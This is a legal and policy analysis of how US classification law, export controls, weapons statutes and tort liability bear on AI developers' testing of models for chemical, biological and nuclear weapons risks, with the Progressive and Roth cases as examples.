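Warren sided with the government. He concluded that the article contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources, and that it was more accurate and comprehensive than anything in print. He thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it would not let someone build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and skilled scientists. He saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war.

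The judge first offered the two sides mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and media representatives, with a lawyer or retired judge in the chair. When this failed, he issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that barred publication of the disputed parts until a full trial. To his knowledge, it was the first order of its kind against a publication in American history.

The case never went to a full trial. In May a researcher working for the defense found government reports on hydrogen weapons on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where officials had released them by mistake. Warren still refused to lift the injunction. On September 16, while the appeal was pending, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a programmer who had worked out much of the same material. The government abandoned the case the next day, since the injunction could no longer keep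 the information secret. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, reports that the magazine published the article in November.

Parker describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent, but it is a weak one because a single trial judge wrote it at a preliminary stage and no higher court reviewed it. His ruling that the statute covers magazine publication and applies to private authors does not bind other courts. Still, the opinion is the closest any court has come to answering whether a private person can create Restricted Data from public facts, and a cautious developer has to assume that another judge might agree with Warren.

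Part of Warren's reasoning applies readily to AI. He gave weight to the skill Morland needed to recognize what was relevant and ask the right questions. A model that sorts the literature for its user supplies some of that skill, so its answer may be more useful to an attacker than the sources behind it. A developer could reply that an answer anyone can get by asking a public chatbot one question is already available to the public. That argument would be stronger for a model already on the market than for an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, which evaluators often test.

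The editors also differed from most developers because officials had told them that the article contained Restricted Data before they announced that they would publish it. Warren found that they had reason to believe disclosure would injure the United States or help another country. Bullock and colleagues point out that this might be difficult to prove about a developer beforehand. It would be easier after the department had warned the developer.

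### Nuclear assistance to foreigners

Much sensitive nuclear information is unclassified, and the Energy Department controls its export under a regulation called Part 810. The regulation covers assistance with producing special nuclear material abroad, and transfers of related technology to foreigners anywhere. The activities listed in the Code of Federal Regulations include enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel and developing reactors. Part 810 therefore mainly concerns how a country gets nuclear material rather than bomb design. An authorization under it never permits the transfer of classified information, or assistance that the exporter knows or should know is for a nuclear explosive.

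Companies can send most civil reactor technology to 51 destinations without advance approval, although they must report the transfers afterward, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *U.S. Department of Energy streamlines American civil nuclear exports to Thailand* (2026). The agency, part of the Energy Department, runs the US nuclear weapons program and works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

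Sharing enrichment or reprocessing technology requires specific authorization for every destination, including the United Kingdom and Canada. A nuclear evaluation is likely to cover both subjects, because a weapons program has to obtain fissile material. A developer that wanted a British specialist to check a model's non-public answer about enrichment would first have to apply to the Energy Department. To give a foreign employee access, the developer would have to describe the technology and list every country where the employee had lived for more than six months. The employee would have to promise in writing not to use the technology for a nuclear explosive or any military purpose. These requirements do not apply to green card holders.

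The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* advises companies to consult the department about employees with several nationalities. The department considers every citizenship and permanent residency the employee holds, an approach similar to the ITAR's.

Like the other export rules, Part 810 exempts public information. The exemption covers anything the public can obtain without restriction, the results of fundamental research, and technology that is published or "prepared for publication".

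The department reads the exemption narrowly when someone adds analysis. In its FAQ, the department discusses a company that wants to give a foreign customer seminars based on published material from government databases. The published material is exempt, but an "interpretation or analysis" of it that is not itself public may fall under Part 810. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) explicitly excluded from the exemption any technical explanation or interpretation that was not already public. The department dropped those words when it rewrote the definition in 2015, but its guidance still takes the same position.

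Language models spend much of their output explaining and combining public documents, so this guidance could subject many confidential transcripts about enrichment to control. A developer could argue that the 2015 definition no longer supports the guidance. The guidance also says only that such analysis "may" be controlled, and the department is bound only by a written interpretation from its General Counsel or one that the Secretary has authorized in writing. A developer can request a ruling and will normally get an answer within 30 days, which is reasonable for a reactor company but too long for outside testers who may have only a week.

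### Why officials can't simply point to the dangerous answers

Developers would like the government to tell them which answers to block, but any useful reply reveals sensitive information. Suppose a developer sends ten answers about weapon design to the Energy Department, and an official marks three as dangerous. The developer now knows that those three are probably right and can guess that the others are less useful. If some of its staff lack clearances, the official has disclosed secrets to them without stating any technical facts.

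Officials faced the same problem when the magazine asked them to verify Morland's article. By replying that part of it was secret, they confirmed to the editors that he had got something right, and their lawsuit made that confirmation public. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013) includes a "no comment policy" for people authorized to hold Restricted Data. The idea is that they should not confirm the accuracy or classification of what outsiders have published, because a confirmation can be as valuable as a leak.

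Even a total score can reveal too much. If officials tell a developer that its model answered nine of ten questions correctly, and the developer still has the transcript, the developer knows it can trust almost every answer. An agency that wants to report such a score may therefore have to write the questions itself and keep the answers on its own classified computers. The developer would then learn that there is a problem without seeing the answers.

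An evaluation can also turn an unclassified finding into a classified one. In biology and chemistry, the company's transcript remains its own, but the agency's grades and comments are government information that officials can classify. If they do, the company keeps the answers but doesn't learn which ones matter. In the nuclear field, the Secretary can even classify the company's own copy. *Identification of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data Information*, an older version of the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, required that possible Restricted Data submitted for review by an authorized holder be treated as at least Confidential, the lowest level of classification, until the department decided.

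This gives developers a reason not to submit transcripts to the government. A company that submits one may lose the right to use it, and if officials warn that the contents are dangerous, the company can no longer claim it had no reason to believe they were. Staying quiet avoids both risks, but then the government learns nothing about the model.

The government has a strong case for refusing to grade a model's individual answers for an uncleared developer, because the grades would teach the developer which answers are correct. Its case is much weaker for withholding an overall conclusion, such as a warning that a model gives worrying help with nuclear weapons and needs stronger safeguards before release, because that doesn't identify any correct answer. Officials can also help a developer block dangerous requests without explaining each decision, as the National Nuclear Security Administration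 did when it built a nuclear classifier with Anthropic.

### Clearances, foreign staff and allied institutes

Governments usually share classified information with a company by clearing some of its employees. A clearance is an official decision, made after a background investigation, that a person is eligible to see secrets up to a certain level. Within that level, she may see only the information that her work for the government requires, a rule known as "need to know". The company itself needs suitable storage and computers, as well as approval to hold classified material.

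A developer with five cleared employees can receive a classified briefing about its model, but those employees can't repeat the details to the uncleared engineers who train it. They might ask the engineers to change the training data without being able to explain why. The engineers could then make the change, but they couldn't judge whether it solves the problem or suggest a better change. If the chief executive has no clearance, she has to rely on advice from subordinates whose evidence she isn't allowed to see when she decides whether to release the model.

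Classification rules restrict foreign staff more than export rules do. A permanent resident may read an export-controlled transcript about a toxin, but security clearances are generally reserved for citizens. The government can give a non-citizen with rare skills limited access to some classified information, but under its industrial security rules that access excludes Restricted Data. A company whose best nuclear physicist is a permanent resident would therefore have to leave her out of the classified part of the work.

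The United States shares Restricted Data with other countries only under formal agreements between governments, so a British or Japanese institute can't gain access just by having its own government clear its staff. The broadest of these agreements is the 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement with the United Kingdom, which allows the two countries to exchange information about nuclear weapon design. The British defense ministry and its weapons laboratory work under that agreement, but the UK AI Security Institute is part of a civilian department and would probably have to obtain nuclear findings through them. An American developer could not send the findings to the institute directly. Most other allies have no agreement as broad, so their institutes may have to accept an American assurance about a model's nuclear abilities without seeing the evidence.

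## Civil and criminal liability for a disclosure

When a company or tester breaks one of these rules, the consequences depend mostly on what they knew and intended. The government can fine a company for an export it thought was lawful. To send someone to prison for an export, prosecutors must prove that the person knew the conduct was illegal. The main weapons crimes require knowledge or intent connected to a weapon or an attack. In a private lawsuit, carelessness can be enough to make a developer liable.

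### Civil fines for honest mistakes

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes the EAR. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties*, the Secretary of Commerce can fine a person for each violation, and the provision does not mention knowledge, intent or carelessness. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties without fault under an earlier export statute. A company that misreads the rules in good faith and sends a ricin transcript to its Canadian employee without a license is therefore probably liable.

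The maximum fine is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR, allows fines of up to $1,271,078 or twice the transaction value, according to the State Department's *Department of State 2025 Civil Monetary Penalties Inflationary Adjustment* (2025). Agencies normally raise these amounts every January, but the White House budget director told them to keep the 2025 figures because a government shutdown had prevented officials from producing the price data needed for the adjustment (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

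BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which bars it from taking part in any transaction subject to the EAR. A denial could cost a developer with foreign offices and data centers far more than the fine.

BIS is often lenient with honest mistakes. According to its penalty guidelines, many violations are isolated, or result from a good-faith misreading of the rules or simple carelessness. When there are no aggravating factors, BIS frequently closes such cases with no action or a warning letter. It also considers whether it would have granted a license if the company had applied, which should help a developer that shared a transcript with a well-run laboratory in an allied country. But BIS treats harm to national security as an aggravating factor, so it is likely to be less lenient if accurate weapons instructions reached the wrong country.

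When BIS settles an ordinary case under the guidelines, the starting amount for the fine is no more than the value of the transaction. A transcript that one colleague emails to another has no invoice, so BIS may look at its market value or at what the company gained from the transfer. Both are hard to estimate for a test result and may be small. In a case that BIS considers egregious, the starting amount can rise to the legal maximum. That decision depends mainly on whether the company acted willfully or recklessly, what its managers knew and how much harm the transfer could do. BIS can impose a fine without proving fault, but the company's state of mind has a large effect on the amount.

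KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a recent case that gives some idea of the size of penalties. A California company sold about $400,000 worth of industrial brushes to two restricted Chinese companies, in 18 violations, and agreed to a $1.7 million penalty, which BIS suspended. BIS had already named the buyers on a public list, but a company that shares a test result may have no such list to guide it, and no sale price either.

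### What counts as knowing

Some EAR prohibitions depend on knowledge, such as the ban in section 744.6 on supporting a weapons program. Another, in BIS's *Part 764*, forbids people to use, store or transfer an item they know was exported illegally. Suppose a team discovers that a foreign contractor received a controlled answer key without the necessary license. Even if the original mistake was innocent, letting him continue to work from that copy could be a second, knowing violation.

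As in the rules on weapons end uses, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge here, and officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded known facts. According to NYU's compliance and enforcement blog, this definition has been in the regulations since 1996. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) argues that BIS has only recently begun to apply it in full. In July 2025, an exporter of chip-design software agreed to a $140 million resolution, including a guilty plea, over exports to China. Its settlement with BIS depended on what the company had reason to know as well as what it actually knew.

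A manager who suspects that an outside tester is passing transcripts to an undisclosed client can't protect himself by not asking. But this applies only if he believes it is highly probable, not merely possible. Anyone who shares a dangerous document knows it could leak, but that alone doesn't mean she knows this recipient will misuse it.

A company's knowledge is harder to determine. A recruiter may know that a contractor is a foreign national, and a virologist may know that a transcript contains a method for producing a toxin, but neither may know both facts. When BIS charged the company Amplifier Research with acting with knowledge of illegal exports, the Export Law Blog pointed out that neither the definition of knowledge nor the rule on violations explains when a company knows something, or whether every employee's knowledge counts. An AI developer can reduce the risk of a mistake by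 having one person check both the transcript and the list of recipients. But if that person approves a transfer that needed a license, the company will find it difficult to argue that it did not know.

### Reporting one's own violation

A company that discovers it has broken the export rules can report itself. For a violation of the EAR, this halves the maximum starting amount of the fine, to half the value of the transaction in an ordinary case and half the legal maximum in an egregious one. Where the standard ceiling applies, half the legal maximum is $187,237 for a single violation.

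To qualify for the reduction, a company must get its report to BIS before the government has learned of the violation from someone else and begun an inquiry. Senior management must also have authorized the report. Anyone may report a violation, but a tester who contacts BIS on her own does not earn the reduction for her employer. For a significant violation, the company should notify BIS as soon as possible and then has 180 days to submit a full account. It can report minor violations briefly and in quarterly batches.

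Deliberately not reporting a significant violation makes the penalty worse. But reporting it does not give the company immunity, and BIS can still refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. DDTC has a similar policy. Under 22 C.F.R. § 127.12, it may reduce the penalty for a company that discloses its own violation, and it will count a failure to report against the company. The ITAR makes reporting compulsory for some destinations. For example, anyone who knows or has reason to know that technical data has gone to China or Iran without authorization must tell DDTC immediately.

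These policies work best when the company knows it has made a mistake. An evaluator may be unsure whether a transcript was specific enough to be controlled, but BIS's guidelines count a possible violation as an apparent one. The company can't assume that being unsure excuses it from reporting. It also has a reason not to report, because once it has told BIS that it may have exported a controlled transcript, it will find it hard to treat the next similar transcript as uncontrolled. A company that values its freedom to share results may prefer to ask for a ruling on the first transcript before sending it to anyone.

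### The prosecution of J. Reece Roth

The Export Control Reform Act and the Arms Export Control Act carry the same criminal penalties, up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for each violation. Both apply these penalties only to people who act "willfully" (for the Arms Export Control Act, see *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse § 2778*). The prosecution of J. Reece Roth shows how that requirement can apply to a researcher.

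Roth was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. In 2004 the US Air Force gave Atmospheric Glow Technologies a contract to develop plasma devices for controlling the flight of small military drones. One of Roth's former students helped run the company, and Roth owned a minority share and worked on the project as a consultant. The Sixth Circuit's appeals opinion, *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), describes what happened next.

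Roth knew from the type of Air Force funding that the research would be subject to export controls, and for the second phase he signed a contract that said so. He still proposed to employ two graduate students, an American and a Chinese national named Xin Dai. After his former student objected, they agreed that the American would handle the controlled data at the company while Dai worked at the university without it. Roth didn't think the separation was necessary, and Dai eventually gained access to the project's weekly reports.

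When Dai was about to finish his doctorate, Roth wanted to replace him with an Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar. Roth told the university's export control officer that the project was military but that the research was in the public domain. She concluded that the data was controlled and told him so by email and telephone. She also warned him not to take anything from the second phase on an upcoming trip to China.

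In May 2006 Roth went to China to lecture and took a paper copy of a weekly report, a flash drive with other reports and a laptop containing a related proposal for a Defense Department agency. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip. But he had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account, and he later gave Nourgostar access to it.

In 2008 a jury convicted Roth on all seventeen counts, fifteen for unlicensed exports and the other two for conspiracy and wire fraud. He received a four-year prison sentence in July 2009, according to the National Law Review.

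On appeal, Roth argued that the government should have had to prove he knew the data was on the Munitions List. The court held that the government only had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful. It reasoned that uninformed people don't export military technology by accident, because doing so requires education and unusual access to military systems. The court accepted that one other appeals court appeared to have required knowledge of the list, but found that several had not. The Export Law Blog reports that Roth took the question to the Supreme Court without success. In 2014 another appeals court upheld the conviction of an American embassy employee who had tried to ship ammunition to Jordan, finding enough evidence that he had acted willfully, according to the South Carolina Law Review's *United States v. Bishop, No. 13-4356*.

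Roth also argued that the data was not controlled because the devices would be tested on commercial aircraft first. The court replied that the controls cover every stage of a project whose final aim is a military product. It added that courts may review whether particular information fits a description on the Munitions List, but not whether an item belongs on the list. A tester on trial could therefore argue that her transcript was not technical data, but not that the government was wrong to list the weaponized agent.

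### What the case means for a testing team

Roth's case is a poor precedent for prosecuting an honest tester. He was working on a military project under a contract that said the data was controlled, and the export compliance official had told him the same. The trial judge instructed the jury that a person who makes a mistake, or believes in good faith that the conduct is lawful, does not act willfully. A tester who shares a transcript because she reasonably believes it is uncontrolled would have a strong defense under that instruction.

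The court's reasoning also fits AI evaluations poorly. The court assumed that people who export military technology have access to military systems and know that the law regulates them. But a model could generate technical data about a weaponized pathogen for a software engineer who has never worked for the military and does not recognize the data for what it is. That engineer is closer to the innocent person whom the court thought the law was unlikely to catch.

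A team's position begins to resemble Roth's if it ignores a warning, for example by sharing a transcript with a foreign colleague after the company's export lawyer has said that the transcript needs a license. Separating the team by nationality helps only if the company maintains the separation, as the weekly reports show. A tester who travels with controlled transcripts on her laptop may be exporting them even if she never opens the files. Newer rules exempt some strongly encrypted data, on conditions that include limits on where people may send or store it.

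Honestly asking for legal advice and following it is much safer, as far as criminal charges are concerned, than not asking, and is some of the best evidence of good faith that a person can have. A team may be tempted not to ask because the advice could later be used as evidence of what it knew, but avoiding a lawyer may look like willful avoidance of the facts.

### Crimes involving weapons

Other federal criminal laws apply regardless of the recipient's nationality. Four are most likely to concern a company that tests whether a model can help with chemical and biological weapons.

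| Statute | What it prohibits | State of mind | Protective or peaceful purposes | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 842(p) | Teaching people to make or use an explosive or weapon of mass destruction, or distributing information about it | Intent that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient intends to | No separate exception | 20 years |
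| 18 U.S.C. 175 | Developing, producing, transferring or possessing a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or helping a foreign state or organization to do so | Knowledge | Excludes protective purposes, genuine research and other peaceful purposes | Life |
| 18 U.S.C. 229 | Developing, producing, transferring, possessing or using a chemical weapon, or helping someone to do so | Knowledge | Excludes toxic chemicals intended for peaceful or protective purposes, in suitable types and quantities | Life; death penalty possible if someone dies |
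| 18 U.S.C. 2339A | Providing material support for listed crimes, including violations of sections 175 and 229 | Knowledge or intent that the support is for such a crime | No separate exception | 15 years; life if someone dies |

Section 842(p) is the provision most relevant to evaluators because it covers sharing information, even if no one builds a weapon. A red-teamer who gives a colleague a transcript about making a toxin is distributing information the section covers. She commits no crime under it if she wants the colleague to fix the model and has no reason to think he is planning an attack. Publishing the same transcript would be reckless, but being aware that an unknown reader might misuse it is different from intending misuse or knowing that a particular recipient plans it.

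Sections 175 and 229 mainly concern physical weapons, and questioning a model produces text, not a toxin. The exceptions for research and protection become important if a company tests a model's instructions in a laboratory. Quantity also matters in that case, because section 175 separately forbids possessing a biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. The laboratory would usually also need to register with the government to work with the most dangerous agents.

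Section 2339A defines material support to include services, training and expert advice, so a corrected transcript could qualify. The defendant must know or intend that the support will help prepare or carry out one of the listed crimes. A virologist who corrects a model's mistakes for a safety team does not meet that condition. She would meet it if she sent her corrections to someone who had told her he wanted to poison people, even if she worked for a safety team.

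In red-team exercises, the tester often pretends to be an attacker. Her messages may say outright that she wants to kill people, and a prosecutor who saw only those messages could misunderstand them. The crime depends on her real intention, which a written assignment, a test plan and a record of who received the results would help to show. These documents would also protect participants in an uplift study such as Amazon's, whose task was to write attack plans for fictional scenarios. However, if the organizers learned that a participant actually intended to carry out a plan, they would have to stop helping him at once.

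Good-faith testing should therefore normally fall outside all four statutes. Congress included no exception for safety work in two of them, so under those two the result depends entirely on proof of the tester's state of mind. A company with good reason to expect to win such a case may still want to avoid the investigation.

### Private lawsuits

Someone injured in an attack could sue the developer whose model helped the attacker. She would probably allege negligence, meaning that the developer's failure to take reasonable care caused her injury. She might also claim that the model was a defective product. Courts have not settled whether AI models count as products, but in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims to proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, in a case about a teenager's suicide.

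The developer would reply that the attacker caused the harm. This is a serious defense, but courts often reject it if the crime was the very danger the defendant should have guarded against. A developer that tests whether its model can help with a toxin attack has shown that it considered such an attack possible. If the model gives useful help in that test, the developer will find it even harder to claim that the attack was unforeseeable.

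The injured person's lawyers could demand the test records before trial. They would look for evidence like that in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California case about a driver and passenger whose Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, but the company sold the car without making inexpensive changes. Besides compensation, the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter similar conduct. The trial judge reduced them to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount.

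A developer that avoids testing also risks liability. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict against manufacturers of asbestos insulation. It held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its field and must test its products for dangers, so it cannot plead ignorance of a danger that reasonable tests would have revealed. A court that applied this rule to AI could find a developer negligent for releasing a model without testing whether it could help with weapons, especially as competitors routinely run such tests. It could also find negligence if the developer knew of a danger and failed to warn the people who could have reduced it.

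The two incentives are easiest to compare by considering what a developer might do with the same dangerous model:

- If it never tests the model, there is no document proving that it knew of the danger. The victim can still argue that it should have known, but will find punitive damages harder to win.
- If it tests the model, finds the danger and releases it unchanged, its own report may be the strongest evidence against it. California allows punitive damages for conscious disregard of other people's safety, and the report would help to prove it.
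- If it tests the model, adds safeguards and tests it again, the records show that it took care. Amazon could use its second round of testing in this way.

On balance, tort law favors testing if the developer is willing to act on the results. But the developer must decide whether to test before it knows what it will find or whether it can fix the problem in time for the release. Many findings are also ambiguous. If a company records that it could not rule out the model giving dangerous help, then releases the model with extra safeguards, a jury may see either prudence or knowing acceptance of a danger.

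The developer's lawyers may therefore allow the test but try to control what people write about it. They may ask testers to record scores and leave out speculation about how many people an attacker could kill. They may also commission the test themselves so they can claim attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential communications with a lawyer out of court. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that this privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so a victim could still ask what the model did, even if she could not read the lawyer's report about it.

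Federal evidence rules do little to keep the developer's original finding out of evidence. They generally prevent a victim from using safety improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, but a test report written before the release is not such an improvement. The developer also can't safely delete the report once it expects a lawsuit, because a court may punish the destruction of evidence.

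Privilege also discourages sharing, because a company that gives a privileged report to an outside tester or a rival normally loses the privilege. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have refused to let a company show a privileged document to the government and then withhold it from private plaintiffs. Unless a liability shield applied, a developer that voluntarily sent such a report to CAISI might therefore have to give it to a victim's lawyers later, even if every export rule allowed the transfer.

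## The view that export controls obstruct safety testing

A developer that wants to stop its model from helping with weapons first needs specialists to find out what weapons information the model can provide. People who think export controls obstruct safety testing accept that the government should limit the spread of such information. They object that the controls also keep some of the best specialists away from the tests, so companies may release models without knowing how dangerous they are.

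### The argument of Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel

Khawam and Schnabel know the licensing agencies' side of the problem. Khawam worked on export controls as a State Department lawyer, and Schnabel was an attorney there for ten years. They and Bloomfield, a law professor, start from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed that their models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. The three think these models probably lacked the critical skills for making a weapon. But they consider thorough testing urgent because later models might soon have those skills.

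Their first premise is that good tests produce controlled information. The Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, has some evidence for this. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, the institute put straightforward questions to public models from four US developers, without trying to get around safeguards. An expert who used to classify items for DDTC helped assess the answers. Every model gave information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category of military items. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. It has kept the categories secret, so outsiders can't tell whether biological weapons were among them.

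The second premise is that many of the world's leading biosecurity specialists are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues mention Canada, the United Kingdom and the European Union. They cite a paper in *Science*, written by researchers at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, that exposed weaknesses in the screening of synthetic DNA orders and helped to fix them. Companies also depend on a small number of outside evaluators, whose staff often include foreign nationals.

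The third premise is that a first license can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish their evaluations within weeks. One round of testing might need several licenses, from different agencies and for different people. The engineers who repair the safeguards afterwards may also have to exchange controlled information.

The developer can then delay the release while its competitors go ahead, test without its foreign specialists, or share the results without a license and risk a penalty. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that some companies will instead cut back on biological testing.

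The argument applies even if officials are well-meaning and competent, because an agency that approved every application in five weeks would still be too late for a four-week test.

### What OpenAI told the White House

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made a similar complaint in an October 27 letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He asked that BIS and DDTC either provide general authorizations for exports and deemed exports related to AI safety work on CBRN "and other sensitive domains" or confirm that companies did not need them. OpenAI could then test its models with vetted staff without what he called a "lengthy license approval process".

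The request for confirmation suggests that OpenAI was partly unsure whether the rules applied to its work. A company in that position may spend time on internal legal review before it applies for a license, or may never apply. Lehane did not say how many licenses OpenAI had requested, how long it had waited or which tests the rules had hindered.

OpenAI also has a commercial interest in looser rules. Most of the eleven-page letter is about electricity, manufacturing and government contracts. In it, OpenAI asks that companies working with CAISI be protected from state laws on the safety of advanced models, and that the sensitive technical data they give CAISI be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A company with foreign staff and customers around the world gains from almost any relaxation of export controls. Lehane did not define "AI safety work", and the tests that protect the public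 are also used to clear products for sale.

That is a reason to check the complaint, but it doesn't make it false. OpenAI asked for permission to do work that costs it money, and three lawyers who do not sell AI models reached much the same conclusion. However, the two sources are less independent than they look, because Bloomfield and colleagues cite OpenAI's letter as a sign that the obstacles are real. OpenAI is well placed to know about these obstacles, but its letter gives no cases or figures about export licenses.

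### Testing with harmless substitutes

The harmless substitute tasks that Bengio and colleagues describe are evidence that legal fears change what researchers do. For example, participants might try to make a pharmaceutical instead of a chemical weapon. The organizers choose a task that shares techniques and equipment with the dangerous one, and compare participants who have the model with participants who have only the internet. If the model helps with the harmless task, the organizers infer that it would also help with the dangerous one.

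A substitute task can overstate or understate the risk. Some developers remove data about pathogens from a model's training data. Such a model could be very helpful for growing ordinary bacteria but of little use for anything dangerous, so the substitute would overstate the risk. The substitute could also understate the risk, because ordinary laboratory procedures are easy to look up. The internet-only group may do well enough that the model appears to add little, although it might add much more to a task with less public guidance.

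Other parts of the problem have no harmless equivalent in the experiment. Participants receive their materials from the organizers or buy them openly, whereas an attacker has to get restricted materials past suppliers' checks. A trial that ends with harmless bacteria gives no evidence about whether the model could help turn an agent into a weapon. It also cannot test the model's safeguards, because they should block only dangerous questions.

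Bengio and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether existing evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. They also attribute this uncertainty to other gaps, such as testing AI tools individually even though an attacker might combine several.

This gives only limited support to the complaint about export controls, because Bengio and colleagues refer to national security laws in general and do not mention licenses. The treaties bind governments, and the American criminal laws that implement them exempt protective research, within limits on types and quantities. Some researchers may therefore be more afraid than the law warrants, though unwarranted fear affects their experiments just as much.

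Even with a complete exemption, researchers would still use substitutes, because no responsible laboratory would hand a dangerous pathogen to novices to see whether a chatbot helped them. The law probably matters more for experienced scientists with secure facilities. Bengio and colleagues report that legal barriers and treaty obligations make it difficult to study whether toxins designed with AI would work, and a specialist laboratory might be able to run such studies safely.

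### How much the rules for allies help

The argument is weakest for information under the EAR. Canada, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the EU's member states all belong to the Australia Group, so the license-free rule for most listed pathogens and toxins covers their citizens. The researchers on the *Science* paper could probably have exchanged most such information freely if they were citizens of the countries where they worked.

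The EAR's effect on safety testing therefore depends on how many of the foreign experts have their latest citizenship or permanent residence outside the group, which Bloomfield and colleagues do not estimate. For instance, a South African virologist in California may need a license for a transcript that her Canadian colleague can read without one.

The argument is much stronger for technical data under the ITAR, because the exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia leave out biological agents. A model's answer about making a pathogen more effective as a weapon would need authorization before any of these experts could see it. The law is strictest about the answers that a safety team most needs to understand, but those answers would also do the most harm if they leaked, so the government has a good reason to want a say in who reads them. It is harder to justify making a British specialist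 wait a month to read one more transcript when the US government already trusts that specialist with comparable material.

Bloomfield and colleagues note that companies usually test for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks at the same time as biological ones. This strengthens their case, because being a citizen of a friendly country helps less in some of those fields. Sharing non-public information about uranium enrichment requires specific authorization from the Energy Department, even if the recipient is a British citizen. She might be able to follow most of the biological tests without a license but have to leave when the subject changed to ricin, weaponization or enrichment.

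Citizens of some countries face a refusal instead of a delay. DDTC's general policy is to deny applications for China and Iran, so a Chinese biologist at an American company has little chance of seeing ITAR data however early her employer applies. The company loses her expertise, but the government intended that result. Even the exemption Bloomfield and colleagues propose might cover only people from low-risk countries.

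### When a license can be ready in time

The month-long wait matters less if the company can complete it before the test. A developer that has tested several generations of models knows it will test another, so it can apply for a multi-year authorization for its regular foreign staff while the next model is still in training. It then doesn't have to wait again with every release.

This works for a stable team and a predictable subject. DDTC's authorization covers "specified technical data" and "named foreign parties", in the words of Bloomfield and colleagues, and an evaluation may come to need other data or other people. Suppose a developer has permission to share data with a Canadian microbiologist about one group of weaponized agents. On the tenth day of a four-week evaluation, the model gives a detailed and unexpected answer about a different kind of agent. The microbiologist is the best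 person to judge the answer, but the authorization does not cover it. A new application would probably still be pending when the test ended.

The same problem arises if the developer discovers on the tenth day that it needs someone new. Outside testers are especially vulnerable to it because the company may choose them late and give them only about a week with the model. They could apply for standing permissions themselves, but when they apply they may not know what information they will receive or from whom.

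The export rules do not require a developer to finish its tests in four weeks, however. The company sets the schedule, and if it allowed three months for testing, it could accommodate a six-week wait for a license. Bloomfield and colleagues answer that competitors will not wait, particularly those in countries without similar rules. They may well be right about how companies behave. But in that case the delay results from both the licensing process and the company's decision about how much time to give safety testing, and licensing reform would not change that decision.

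### What a team without foreign persons can do

Bloomfield and colleagues describe the alternative as limiting the tests to US citizens. The law is less strict than that because it also allows permanent residents, so a French virologist with a green card could stay on the team.

Much of the work in an evaluation also doesn't require rare expertise. Software grades most benchmarks. The participants in an uplift study are supposed to be novices, and a company can recruit them among US persons without weakening the experiment. The company needs specialists mainly to write the questions, judge the answers and lead the red-team exercises.

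A foreign specialist can do some of this work without seeing any controlled output. A British virologist in London could write test questions and a marking guide from her own knowledge and send them to San Francisco. Information coming into the United States is not a US export, though British law may require a license to send it. American colleagues could then grade the model's answers and tell her the scores. She could not lead a red-team exercise this way, because she would have to read each answer before deciding what to ask next.

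Just Security's article recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense contractors already use to manage this kind of restriction. An AI company's plan would include logs of what employees ask its internal models, personnel screening, secure storage, training and regular audits. It would let the company keep its foreign staff and reduce the risk that one of them accidentally receives controlled information. But the plan only enforces the restriction. Without a license, a foreign employee still can't read a transcript containing controlled information, even if she is the expert best able to judge it.

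The effect of her absence depends on who else is available. For a widely studied pathogen, a company could probably find an equally skilled citizen or permanent resident among the many microbiologists in the United States. But a narrow specialty might have only a few experts anywhere. Bloomfield and colleagues believe that teams without foreign persons are less effective, which is plausible, but they cite no comparison. A developer could test this by giving the same model to a restricted team and a mixed team, on a subject that needs no license, and counting the dangerous abilities each team found.

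### Evidence of delay

Neither Bloomfield and colleagues nor Lehane names an evaluation that a licensing requirement delayed. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often choose substitute tasks, but not how many would have chosen differently if the law had allowed it. American developers do cooperate with the UK AI Security Institute, but they have not explained publicly whether they do so under licenses or by leaving out the controlled details.

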